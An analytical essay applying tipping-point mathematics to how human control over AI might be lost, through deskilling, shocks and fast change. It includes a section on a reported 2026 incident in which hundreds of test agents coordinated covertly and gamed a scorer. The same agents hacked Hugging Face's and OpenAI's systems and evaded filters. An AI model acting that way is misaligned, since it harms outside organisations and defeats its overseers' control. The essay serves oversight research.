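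However, the simulated people start near H = 0.8 and D = 0.1, not in the autonomous state. Because γ and δ are both 0.5, delegation grows whenever H is less than K + D. At K = 0.9, that sum starts at 1.0, which H can never exceed, so delegation grows until dependence is complete, even without noise. At K = 0.85, delegation rises by about 0.007 in the first step while capability rises by only 0.005, and H never reaches K + D.

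This check is approximate because the simulations also include "scope", the share of tasks AI can do, which is not in the two equations. But the supplement to the paper also reports a threshold near 0.85 in the equations without noise, so random variation cannot explain it. The starting point probably accounts for much of the early collapse. A society that began fully autonomous and met slowly improving AI might hold out much closer to K = 1 than one that had already begun to delegate. The figure of 0.85 therefore describes one starting position followed for 200 steps, not a general limit on AI capability.

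The claim of irreversibility also needs correcting. Park, Kim and Han write that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover, and in their supplement they estimate that recovering from zero to half capability takes about 2,000 time units. That estimate assumes learning stays as slow as it is at the start. In their equation, learning speeds up as capability returns, and solving the equation with AI removed gives a recovery time of about 92 time units (elsewhere they give 77.8). Losing nine-tenths of one's capability under full delegation takes nearly as long as this recovery. People stay trapped in this model because delegation does not fall by itself, so someone would have to take the AI away.

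### Practice and failures

Park, Kim and Han tested two remedies at K = 0.9. When people had to do 20 per cent of tasks without AI, final capability rose from 0.159 to 0.305. Their abstract reports this as "92% more capability", but it is still far below the 0.5 that they treat as resilient. Capability reached that level only when people had to do 40 per cent of tasks without AI, which raised it to 0.528.

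Periodic AI failures have a similar effect, because they force people to practise. Capability was 0.127 with perfectly reliable AI and 0.346 when AI was unavailable in a quarter of the steps, a 2.7-fold increase. The direction is plausible, but the size is uncertain, because the main text gives a capability of 0.16 for failures in 5 per cent of steps and the supplement gives about 0.35.

In the cubic example, either remedy would lower p. Both act on delegation, so they could help even if AI capability keeps rising.

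### Four declines and fifteen countries

To set the forgetting rate, Park, Kim and Han took one reported decline from each of four fields.

| Field | Reported decline | Exposure | Forgetting rate β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students using GPT-4 | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Endoscopists using AI | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week |
| Navigation with GPS | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month |
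| Airline pilots using autopilot | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month |

Park, Kim and Han calculated β as −ln(1 − decline)/time. With one observation and one adjustable number, this formula fits any decline perfectly. It also describes simple exponential forgetting, which has no threshold, so the four fits can't show whether a threshold exists. They acknowledge that the evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

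Some of the declines measure something other than forgetting. The pilots' 38 per cent is the share who failed a test, and the navigation figure comes from a correlation between GPS use and spatial memory. The student figure comes from a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* recounts that unrestricted GPT-4 raised practice scores by about 48 per cent, but students who had used it then did 17 per cent worse in a closed-book exam than those who had practised without AI. The students who used GPT-4 may have learned less without forgetting anything they already knew.

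The larger test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. Park, Kim and Han substitute each country's internet adoption for D. With three shared parameters, their model accounts for 94.6 per cent of the variation in 102 scores. Fitting a separate straight line to each country accounts for slightly more, 98.1 per cent, but takes 30 parameters, so the model scores better on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters.

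This is less impressive than it sounds, because scores differ far more between countries such as Finland and Indonesia than they change within either, so a model that starts each country at the right score will explain most of the variation. If the starting values come from the 2003 scores, the model uses 15 numbers in addition to the three counted. Being online is also not the same as delegating mathematics to a machine, and nearly all of the data predate ChatGPT.

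The PISA results released in September 2026 continued the trend, with global declines in all three subjects, as Schwartz (2026) reports in *3 Takeaways From the Latest PISA Test of Reading, Math, and Science*. Downes (2026), in *PISA 2025*, notes that the OECD's announcement mentions socio-economic factors, digital distraction and AI use as possible causes, but not Covid. Education International's *New PISA report reveals decline in student performance amid chronic teacher shortage* (2026) adds the lack of teachers. In the United Kingdom, England's results have broadly held since 2022, while Scotland's and Wales's fell in reading and mathematics. Ashman (2026), in *A first look at PISA 2025*, connects this with their different school reforms. This is one commentator's interpretation, but technology alone cannot explain the difference, because pupils in all three nations have the same phones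 and chatbots.

### Measuring K with exams

To estimate K for real systems, Park, Kim and Han divide AI scores by expert human scores on four tests: general knowledge, short programming problems, the United States medical licensing exam and the bar exam. They cap the ratio at 1. GPT-3.5 averages 0.57, GPT-4 averages 0.86 and GPT-4.1, from April 2025, averages 0.96. With a lower estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result, its average drops to 0.83, which moves it from above the supposed threshold to below it.

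These tests are too easy to show where current systems stand. Four of the five models in the comparison reach the cap on the medical exam, the earliest in March 2023. If the exam ratio is taken as K, then K has been 1 in medicine since then, and the doctors' autonomous state has been unstable for more than three years. A lag could explain why they have not all become dependent. A simpler explanation is that a written exam tests only a small part of a doctor's work, so an exam ratio of 1 overstates K. The cap would also hide any further progress.

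The scope of a measure of K raises the same problem. Park, Kim and Han argue that calculators are harmless, despite being nearly perfect at arithmetic, because arithmetic is a tiny share of what people do. A useful measure would therefore have to cover whole jobs, including the parts that exams leave out.

### A threshold that depends on the sign of AI's effect

In the equations of Park, Kim and Han, more capable AI always pushes towards dependence. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, by Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, allows AI to either help or harm. The model has two human variables, reasoning in new situations (X) and accumulated knowledge (Y), both on a scale like that of IQ. Each variable supports the other, and without AI they settle at about X = 88 and Y = 105.

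AI can strengthen or weaken each of these links, and the effect grows with the ratio of machine to human capability. Machine capability adjusts quickly to a ceiling, which is the sum of a part that depends on human abilities and a part, K₀, that does not. K₀ is a different quantity from the K of Park, Kim and Han, so their values cannot be compared.

The fold appears when AI weakens the link from reasoning to knowledge, for example because people stop working things out as they learn. In the main example, the weakening would approach 1.5 times the link's original strength as AI capability grew without limit, so the link would eventually reverse. As K₀ rises, the stable state falls, and at K₀ = 11.98 it merges with an unstable one and vanishes. If AI weakens only this link, a fold appears only once the maximum weakening reaches 1.234 times the link's original strength, compared with 2.605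 times if AI weakens only the opposite link, from knowledge to reasoning. If AI strengthens the links instead, both human abilities rise.

Solving the equations at the fold gives X of about 51 and Y of about 32. By then, knowledge has fallen by more than 70 points, nearly five standard deviations. Almost all the harm would come before the threshold, in a decline anyone could see, so a policy of staying just below 11.98 would make no sense. Jolakoski and colleagues chose the strengths of AI's effects to explore the model and did not estimate them from data. They know of no multi-year record of human thinking under sustained AI use that would allow such an estimate.

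The two models disagree about whether better AI is enough to destroy the good equilibrium. In Jolakoski and colleagues' model, that depends on how people use AI, which experiments can study.

### Does using AI erode skill?

In several experiments, people did worse once AI help ended. In randomised trials with 1,222 participants, Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that AI improved results in mathematics and reading tasks while it was available. Once it was removed, people performed worse and gave up more often. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a review, describes a randomised trial in which AI access reduced how well developers mastered an unfamiliar code library. The review cautions that such results do not establish a lasting loss of skill, and it cites another experiment that found no later decline.

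How people use AI help seems to matter more than whether they have it. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who asked AI for help did worse once it was gone. But their later skill was more closely related to how much they had kept reasoning independently than to how many requests they had made. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and notes that assistants that withhold direct answers can prevent the loss of skill. In the Turkish experiment, a tutoring version of GPT-4 with such restrictions left no significant deficit in the exam. These findings favour Jolakoski and colleagues' conditional threshold over one set by AI capability alone.

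The evidence on experienced professionals is thinner and contradictory. The endoscopy figure in the calibration comes from a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors who examine the bowel for growths called adenomas. In examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the study was not randomised and compared two three-month periods, so a changing mix of patients or the season might explain the drop. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

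A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 provides contrary evidence. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of patients before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after its removal. The seven inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. Their final rate was not significantly different from their starting rate after adjustment for differences between patients.

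The trial is small, but it gives some evidence against a large effect. For the experienced doctors, a drop as steep as the Polish one would correspond to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just below the 95 per cent interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different growths, but the calibration's 21 per cent now looks more like a high estimate than a typical one.

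The Norwegian design is also the closest thing here to a test for hysteresis, since it raises the forcing, lowers it again and checks whether skill returns to its old level. Skill did return at the one level of AI use the trial covered. To find a threshold, researchers would have to repeat this at several levels of delegation and hold each for long enough for skills to settle. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes a suitable measure, which compares how well people decide without help after a period of assistance with how well they would have decided had they never had it. If the loss grew steadily with delegation and disappeared when people took the work back, there would be no sign of a fold. If the loss jumped suddenly between two neighbouring levels and skill did not recover when delegation returned to the lower one, that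 would be strong evidence of a fold.

### From lost skill to lost control

A proven threshold in skill would leave the question about control open, because H measures whether people can do a task themselves, while control is whether they can direct, correct or stop the system that does it. Patients, for example, can refuse surgery that they could not perform themselves. Conversely, expert reviewers have no control if they are not allowed to stop a release.

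Skill matters most where checking the work takes the same ability as doing it. A reviewer who can no longer program will miss faults in code, but a computer can check a formal proof even if none of the people using it could have written the proof. Delegation might even improve oversight if people used the time it frees to learn to supervise. Park, Kim and Han tried a version of this with two skills and found that moving effort to the second skill helps only while AI is weak at it. If AI becomes good at supervision, people will be tempted to delegate that too.

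Lost skill can also weaken control by making it too harmful to turn the AI off. A hospital whose doctors can no longer work without AI could legally turn it off, but patients would suffer. In the cubic equation, this would appear as p rising when x falls, because dependence itself creates pressure to delegate. Control would then collapse at an outside pressure below 0.385.

The software firm can measure skill and control separately by testing its reviewers' programming and, as before, planting faults and counting how many they stop. If programming scores fell while the share of faults caught stayed at 0.8, the firm would have lost skill but not control. Only a threshold in the share of faults caught would count as bifurcation tipping in human control, and none of the studies above has measured it.

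## Testing for a shock that ends human control

Human control could also end under conditions in which it might otherwise have lasted for centuries. In noise-induced tipping, random disturbances push the state across the basin boundary while every parameter stays fixed. When resignations at the software firm reduced the share of dangerous changes caught by humans to 0.5, the firm recovered. A drop to 0.35, below the boundary at 0.4, would have ended effective review, even with the same volume of code, budget and hiring rules.

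An analyst can test a written scenario for this route by holding the forcing constant, as in the test for a threshold, and then varying the chance events. If the forcing is held past a threshold, control fails in every version. Under noise-induced tipping, control fails early in some versions, late in others, and in many not at all within the period the scenario covers. A scenario that depends on one leak or malfunction therefore has to include the size of the shock relative to the margin and how often shocks of that size occur.

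### How long small disturbances take

Suppose that small random pushes act on the state all the time:

dx = −V′(x) dt + σ dW

V is the height of the landscape and V′ its slope, so the first term pulls the ball downhill. In the second term, dW stands for random pushes that average zero and are independent from one moment to the next, and σ is their strength. If the noise is weak, the mean time the ball takes to get from its valley into the next one is about

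τ ≈ 2π/√(V″(a)|V″(b)|) · exp(2ΔV/σ²)

Here a is the position of the valley floor and b that of the hilltop, V″(a) and V″(b) are the curvatures of the landscape at those points, and ΔV = V(b) − V(a) is the height of the hill. Physicists call the equation Kramers' formula. The exponential dominates it because it contains the ratio of the hill's height to the strength of the shaking.

With no pressure to delegate, the cubic equation from the previous section corresponds to the landscape V = x⁴/4 − x²/2. The valley floor is at x = 1, and the hilltop, at x = 0, is 0.25 higher. The curvatures at these points are 2 and −1, so the factor in front of the exponential is 2π/√2, or about 4.4. One time unit again stands for a year.

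| Noise σ | Usual spread of x around 1 | Mean wait | Chance of tipping within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 13,200 years | 0.08% |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 1,150 years | 0.9% |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 100 years | 9% |

Between the first row and the last, the disturbances grow by 60 per cent and the wait shrinks by a factor of about 130. An observer would see control fluctuate somewhat more around the same average. The formula is less accurate for strong noise, and at σ = 0.4 it underestimates the wait by about a tenth, which is small compared with the 130-fold change.

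The same sensitivity makes the formula a poor forecasting tool. Someone who measured σ as 0.25 when it was really 0.3 would overestimate the wait more than tenfold, and nobody can measure disturbances to human control to within 20%. An error in the height of the hill distorts the forecast in a similar way, and slow erosion can lower the hill until small shocks are enough to cause tipping. Waiting times also vary widely around the mean. Their distribution is nearly exponential, so with a mean of 100 years, half of all such institutions would tip within 70 years.

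The formula is more useful for checking explanations based on noise. Noise alone could explain the collapse that Park, Kim and Han found at an AI capability of 0.90 only if the mean escape time from the autonomous state were well under 200 steps, the length of each run.

### When one jump is enough

Small pushes have to move the ball up the slope, so the height of the hill matters. A large enough jump lands the ball on the far side however high the hill is, so only the margin matters, which is the horizontal distance from the ball to the hilltop.

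How often such jumps occur depends on the tail of the shock distribution, which describes how quickly large shocks become rare. Suppose one shock a year lowers x by at least 0.1, and the share of shocks larger than s is (0.1/s)². In this heavy-tailed distribution, half of the shocks are smaller than 0.14, but one in a hundred exceeds the margin of 1, so the mean wait for one that large is 100 years. If the sizes followed a bell curve with the same median, a single shock that large would come about once in 540,000 years, and tipping would nearly always require a run of shocks in quick succession.

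Heavy tails also change which improvements help. Doubling every restoring force doubles the height of the hill. This raises the mean wait from 100 years to about 1,150 under small continuous pushes with σ = 0.4, but leaves it at 100 years under heavy-tailed jumps because the hilltop has not moved.

A record with no large shocks is weak reassurance when shocks are heavy-tailed. With one such shock a year for 20 years, the chance that none exceeds the margin is 82 per cent. The largest would typically be about 0.54, so the record would usually contain nothing close to fatal.

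Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, links extreme losses from AI to crossing a threshold. In the paper's model, a control parameter, such as computing power or the intensity of attacks on a system's safeguards, varies at random near a critical value. The loss is zero unless the parameter exceeds that value, in which case the system jumps to a distant state and the loss depends on how far it jumps. Perrier argues that the probability of a very large loss is then close to the probability of crossing the threshold, and that the losses have a heavy tail.

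For a crossing to produce heavy-tailed losses by itself, the jump must grow without limit as the parameter approaches the threshold from above. Suppose the parameter has crossed by some amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. If the loss is 1 divided by that amount, it exceeds 100 in one crossing out of a hundred and 1,000 in one out of a thousand, which is a heavy tail. But in Perrier's working example, a fold, the jump grows with the square root of the amount, so the loss never exceeds 1 and a very small crossing causes almost no loss. A fold therefore does not produce heavy-tailed losses by itself, although losses can still be heavy-tailed if the parameter's own distribution is.

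Even in the favourable case, the theorem overstates the probability of disaster. The largest losses come only from parameter values just above the threshold, so they are much rarer than threshold crossings. Perrier's model also puts the randomness in the forcing rather than the state, so it describes bifurcation tipping at an unpredictable moment. It assumes that the system jumps at once, but if the parameter passes a fold only briefly, it can return before the state has moved far. Perrier's recommendation to keep the parameter well away from its critical value would still be sensible, but nobody knows which parameter to watch.

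### A minimum viable level of capability

A shock can also remove the people and habits on which control depends. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models adaptive capacity z, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, on a scale from 0 to 1:

dz/dt = ηsz^γ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

People build capacity at rate η when they explore, which means diagnosing, testing and correcting things for themselves, and lose it at rate ρ when they do not. Exploration, s, falls as AI assistance, a, rises: s = s₀ − αa. The exponent γ is assumed to be greater than 1 because capacity is harder to rebuild once mentors and working routines have gone. This assumption creates an unstable equilibrium, which Battu calls "a minimum viable capability". If capacity drops below that level, it keeps falling even though the high equilibrium still exists.

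Battu's illustrative values are η = 4, ρ = 1, γ = 2, s₀ = 0.85 and α = 0.6. The high equilibrium disappears at an assistance level of about 0.58. At an assistance level of 0.5, s is 0.55, and setting dz/dt to zero gives z(1 − z) = 0.2045. The solutions are z = 0.71, which is the high equilibrium, and z = 0.29, which is the minimum viable level.

Suppose a company loses most of its experienced staff in a merger, and its capacity z drops from 0.71 to 0.25 within a month while its use of AI stays the same. At 0.25, people build capacity at a rate of 0.103 and lose it at 0.113, so z keeps falling towards zero. If z had dropped only to 0.35, they would have built capacity at 0.175 and lost it at 0.158, and z would have climbed back to 0.71. To tip the company, the shock has to destroy about 60 per cent of its capacity, or about 95 per cent if it had no AI assistance.

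One unit of time is how long completely unused capacity would take to shrink by 63 per cent. After the drop to 0.25, capacity falls by only about 0.01 in the first unit, so managers could easily conclude that the company had settled at a lower but stable level.

A temporary surge in AI use can do the same damage. If an emergency pushes assistance from 0.5 to its maximum of 1, the high equilibrium vanishes during the surge. On a short time scale this is an overshoot of a threshold, but a modeller who studies decades could treat it as a shock. Solving the equation shows that capacity falls from 0.71 to 0.29 in about 1.8 units of time. After a longer surge, returning assistance to 0.5 no longer restores capacity. Switching the AI off would lower the minimum viable level from 0.29 to 0.05, so it would still restore capacity after a surge of up to about 4.6 units.

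None of these values comes from data, and adaptive capacity is not the same as control. The boundary also depends on the assumption about γ. Battu notes that when γ is below 1, capacity recovers smoothly and this kind of collapse does not occur. Assistance that prompts people to explore more would lower the boundary instead of raising it.

Random disturbance is useful elsewhere in Battu's model, because people's experiments shake an organisation out of routines that no longer work. The escape formula applies again, with σ² proportional to the capacity to experiment, z. If the exponent is 4 at first, halving z raises it to 8 and makes the wait for escape about 55 times longer. A society that had lost most of its capacity to experiment along with control would be much less likely to regain control by chance.

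### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking skills with reduced safeguards and meant to isolate them from the internet and one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had set up a shared message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. No human had directed them to attack another company.

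*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to some internal datasets and credentials but no sign of tampering with public models. The company closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. The broadcaster KQED reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible.

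OpenAI reacted more slowly. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first entry on an unauthorised message board dates from 12 May. An internal team saw some of this activity later that month, but the security alert that led OpenAI to the agents did not come until 19 July. By then the agents had moved on to OpenAI's own networks and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI then stopped the test runs, locked away the model mainly responsible and paused part of its training.

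In the landscape picture, the system absorbed this shock. Hugging Face lost control of some of its servers and regained it within days, while OpenAI lost control of its agents for about ten weeks. Human control over AI in general barely changed. An absorbed shock shows that the margin was larger than the shock, but not by how much.

Some of the recovery may also have been luck. Many of the agents stopped early on 12 July because their runs had ended, and METR does not know why so many ended at once. The agents were also not trying hard to hide from people, and their attempts to disguise their actions were aimed at the automated scorer. In the personal account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, METR investigator Cotra (2026) warns that later groups of agents could cover their tracks better, so the next serious case might give no clear warning.

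Cotra is more concerned about how much larger the incidents have become. Six months earlier, the typical publicly documented case of cheating involved a single agent that edited a test or opened an answer file. Cotra feels that this incident is more than halfway to a full AI takeover. That is one person's impression, but the jump from one agent to more than a thousand needs an explanation. It could be a rare large draw from a heavy-tailed distribution, or the distribution could be shifting as AI systems improve. The second explanation has more support, because OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model. If the distribution is shifting, σ is rising, and a waiting time calculated from last year's incidents is too long.

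The frequency of shocks is harder to judge. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) lists several other cases from 2026. Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during security tests. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal in June, OpenAI agents worked around a filter on a United Nations data site, and an open-source hacking tool exposed the data of more than 65,000 people in South Korea. Some of these cases were disclosed only after July, when companies had more reason to search their records, so the disclosure dates are weak evidence of whether incidents are becoming more common.

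Counting each entry once and adding Hugging Face gives seven shocks, all absorbed. If they were independent draws from one unchanging distribution, this record would still be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a chance of up to 35 per cent that the next shock is not absorbed. The true chance may be tiny, but seven shocks are too few to show that.

### A preview, or a sign of resilience?

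In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes recent cybersecurity incidents as "a real-world preview" of losing control of AI. Bengio also co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the United Nations General Assembly set up. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) identifies three conditions that coincided in July: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel concludes that stopping the July incident does not guarantee that people can control more capable agents, but it does not predict a severe loss of control.

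The same events also support a more hopeful reading, in which the system returned to its stable state and is now harder to push out of it. The victim noticed the attack, used AI of its own to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and restored its systems without help from OpenAI, whose agents were attacking it. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of the agents' written reasoning, which it had not applied to these tests. It estimates that the present monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach.

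Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the incident shows a failure of corporate oversight rather than uncontrollable AI, and that the panel neglects ordinary legal liability. OpenAI's follow-up tests partly support this view, because the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. Much of the shock therefore came from conditions that a company had chosen and could change. The panel also accepts that basic security practices were overlooked, but it is more concerned about agents that adopt their own goals and conceal their actions.

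The hopeful reading is right about this shock but holds less well for larger ones, because the recovery depended on an alert victim and on agents that did not resist being stopped. When Bengio calls the breach a "preview", he assumes that later incidents will be similar but larger. The breach is good evidence that agents can cause shocks nobody planned, but it does little to help locate the basin boundary.

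A shock can also push the state away from the boundary by provoking reform. Gardels's *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* recounts that the head of one AI company told the computer scientist Stuart Russell that governments would act only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and considered this the best case. In the model, the shock must be large enough to bring about reform but smaller than the margin. If shocks are heavy-tailed, nobody can count on one of that size coming before one that exceeds the margin.

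### Are AI incidents independent?

The calculation with seven absorbed shocks assumed that the shocks were independent. If several had a common cause, they are weaker evidence that the next one will be absorbed. If the seven amount to only three independent draws, the upper limit on the chance of failure next time rises from 35 to 63 per cent. A common cause is plausible because developers train their agents in similar ways, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI links the misaligned goals to current training methods.

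Dependence also makes the shocks larger. Suppose each of N agents gives human control a random push of the same strength. Independent pushes partly cancel, so their combined strength grows only with √N. For 1,200 agents, the combined push is about 35 times as strong as one agent's. If all the agents always push together, it is 1,200 times as strong. In general the factor is √(N + N(N − 1)r), where r is the correlation between any two agents' pushes. For 1,200 agents, a correlation of 0.1 gives a factor of 381.

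Far weaker correlations between agents would still shorten the mean wait given by the escape formula. If 1,200 independent agents produced σ = 0.25, a correlation of about 0.0004 between them would raise σ to 0.3 and cut the mean wait from 13,200 years to 1,150. A correlation of 0.0013 would raise σ to 0.4 and cut the wait to 100 years. No one could rule out correlations that small among copies of the same model.

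The agents in the July breach were far from independent. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had at some point received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent. Much of the dependence existed before the agents exchanged any messages, because they were copies of a few models facing the same obstacles. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Messages then increased the dependence. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another sent it a "GO" and a deadline. Other agents refused to take part, so the agents' behaviour was highly but not completely correlated.

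Shocks can also depend on one another over time, which Kramers' formula excludes. In the cubic model, four pushes of 0.3 spread over four years do no lasting harm, because x recovers most of the way after each. Four such pushes in successive weeks carry x from 1 to below 0, and the system tips. Clusters like this are more likely when agents leave notes for their successors. In early July OpenAI rebuilt the system that the agents had been using as a message board, which erased their messages. New agents had a board running again by 8 July.

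When shocks share a cause, a single correction can remove many of them at once. If a change in training stopped agents from pursuing impossible tasks regardless of the consequences, the fix would apply to every copy of the new model. But the danger is greater where attackers and defenders rely on the same technology. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had to switch to a model it could run on its own machines. If that model had shared a flaw with the attacking agents, the flaw could have made the shock larger and the recovery slower.

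## Testing for change that is too fast to follow

An institution can pass both previous tests and still lose control through rate-induced tipping. Good oversight might be sustainable at every level of AI capability and able to survive any likely shock, yet people might not be able to adapt it quickly enough as capability rises. The safe state still exists in this case, but the system has fallen too far behind it.

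### How far behind is too far?

For this route it helps to describe the software firm by its review capacity c, the number of code changes a week that its people can check properly. Managers hire and train until capacity matches the weekly volume of changes V, so V is the equilibrium:

dc/dt = k(V − c)

With k = 2 per year, the firm closes 63 per cent of any shortfall in six months. If V rises by v a year, the shortfall grows at rate v and shrinks at k times its own size, so it levels off at v/k. Suppose the firm can tolerate a shortfall of up to 300 changes a week, but beyond that overworked reviewers quit faster than managers can replace them. The margin R is then 300, and the critical speed is kR, or 600 extra weekly changes per year.

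If volume grows by 400 a year, capacity trails it by 200 and the firm copes indefinitely. At 800 a year the shortfall rises toward 400, passing 300 after about eight months. The result is the same whether the firm started with 1,000 changes a week or 10,000. A short burst of growth can exceed the critical speed without harm. After six months at 800 a year the shortfall is only about 250, and if growth stops then, the firm catches up.

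Ashwin and colleagues introduce rate-induced tipping with a linear model of this kind, in which they call R the tipping radius. Tipping in this model depends on the speed of the equilibrium, which is the speed of the forcing multiplied by how far the equilibrium moves for each unit of forcing. Even a very slow forcing can therefore move the equilibrium too fast for the system to follow. In the predator–prey model of *When very slow is too fast* (2019), the equilibrium moves by 1/(1 − η)² for each unit of forcing, where η is a quantity between 0 and 1. At η = 0.9 that would be 100 units. The prey keep up when the forcing changes at a rate of 0.005 and collapse at 0.006, even though this forcing is slower than the system's own processes. Something similar could happen with AI if a modest technical advance required a completely different kind of oversight, for example because systems that used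 to advise began to act on their own.

In *Rethinking the Definition of Rate-Induced Tipping*, Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau (2021) solve the linear equation for an equilibrium that grows exponentially. The solution's lag behind the equilibrium grows without limit, but the system doesn't tip, because the model has no basin boundary and every solution converges on the same path. They conclude that distance from the equilibrium is a poor definition of tipping. They instead define a system as tipping when the path that used to attract nearby solutions stops attracting them.

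If the firm's volume doubles every year, capacity settles at about 74 per cent of volume. Whether the firm tips depends on the kind of margin it has. With a fixed margin of 300 changes a week, it tips once volume passes roughly 1,170 changes a week. A firm that reached the same volume slowly would be fine, so this is not a critical level, though an observer could mistake it for one. If the firm could instead cope as long as it checked at least half of all changes, it would tip only if volume grew more than about 7.4-fold a year, whatever its size.

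### A drift with a critical rate

In the linear model the pull towards the equilibrium gets stronger the further the state falls behind. Real recovery may weaken with distance, as it does in another example from Ashwin and colleagues:

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ

Here μ is a constant and λ rises at a steady rate r. With μ = 0.25 and λ held fixed, x has a stable equilibrium at −λ − 0.5 and a basin boundary at −λ + 0.5, above which x grows without bound. As λ rises, the equilibrium and the boundary both move down but stay 1 apart. A test that holds λ fixed therefore finds a stable equilibrium with the same margin at every value of λ.

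To see whether x can keep up, measure it relative to the moving landscape. With y = x + λ, the equilibrium is always at y = −0.5 and the boundary at y = 0.5. Since λ grows at rate r, the equation becomes

dy/dt = y² − μ + r

The right side is zero at y = ±√(μ − r), which are real only if r is at most μ. The critical rate is therefore μ, or 0.25.

At r = 0.2, y settles at about −0.22, so the state trails its equilibrium by 0.28. While the drift continues, it also lowers the threshold for a runaway to about y = 0.22. A shock then only has to raise y by about 0.45 to cause a runaway, compared with 1 without drift.

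At r = 0.3, y has no equilibrium. Starting from −0.5, it crosses 0.5 after about 10.3 time units and reaches infinity about two units later. Until y crosses 0.5, x moves in the right direction, falling from −0.5 to −2.6 while its equilibrium falls from −0.5 to −3.6. Someone who checked only whether oversight was improving would see improvement throughout that time.

The state falls behind because its speed is limited. The pull on x, 0.25 − y², peaks at 0.25 when y = 0, halfway to the boundary, and weakens past that point. The linear formula kR leaves out this limit. With a recovery rate of k = 1 near the equilibrium and a margin of R = 1, it gives a critical speed of 1, which is four times too high. An institution that recovers quickly from small setbacks may therefore be much less able to keep up with a fast trend than those recoveries suggest.

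A late start lowers the critical rate further. If y is already at 0.3 when the drift begins, the critical rate is μ − 0.3², or 0.16. According to Hastings and colleagues, noise can also lower it.

The equation for y has a fold at r = μ, but Ashwin and colleagues warn against classifying this example as bifurcation tipping. The rate r does not change over time, and the original system never loses its equilibrium, only the ability to follow it.

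### The check that comes first

So far λ has risen without end. In most scenarios the forcing moves from one level to another and then stops, and a fast move is dangerous only if it is also large enough. The table shows how far λ has to rise in the example, at each rate, before stopping the rise no longer prevents the loss of the state.

| Rate r | Time until the state is lost | Rise in λ by then |
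|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or less | never | none is enough |
| 0.26 | 27.5 | 7.1 |
| 0.3 | 10.3 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.03 |
| instantaneous | 0 | just over 1 |

A rise of less than 1 cannot tip the system at any speed. The state always moves towards its equilibrium, so it stays at least as far from the boundary as it would if it stood still, and the boundary would overtake a stationary state only after a rise of 2√μ = 1. The direction of change also matters, because a fall in λ moves the boundary away from the state, which then catches up with its equilibrium however fast λ falls.

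O'Keeffe and Wieczorek turned this into a general check, which they call basin instability. An equilibrium is basin unstable if its position at one level of the forcing lies outside its own basin of attraction at another level. If it does, some change between the two levels is fast enough to tip the system. If the state is a single number, no speed is fast enough without basin instability.

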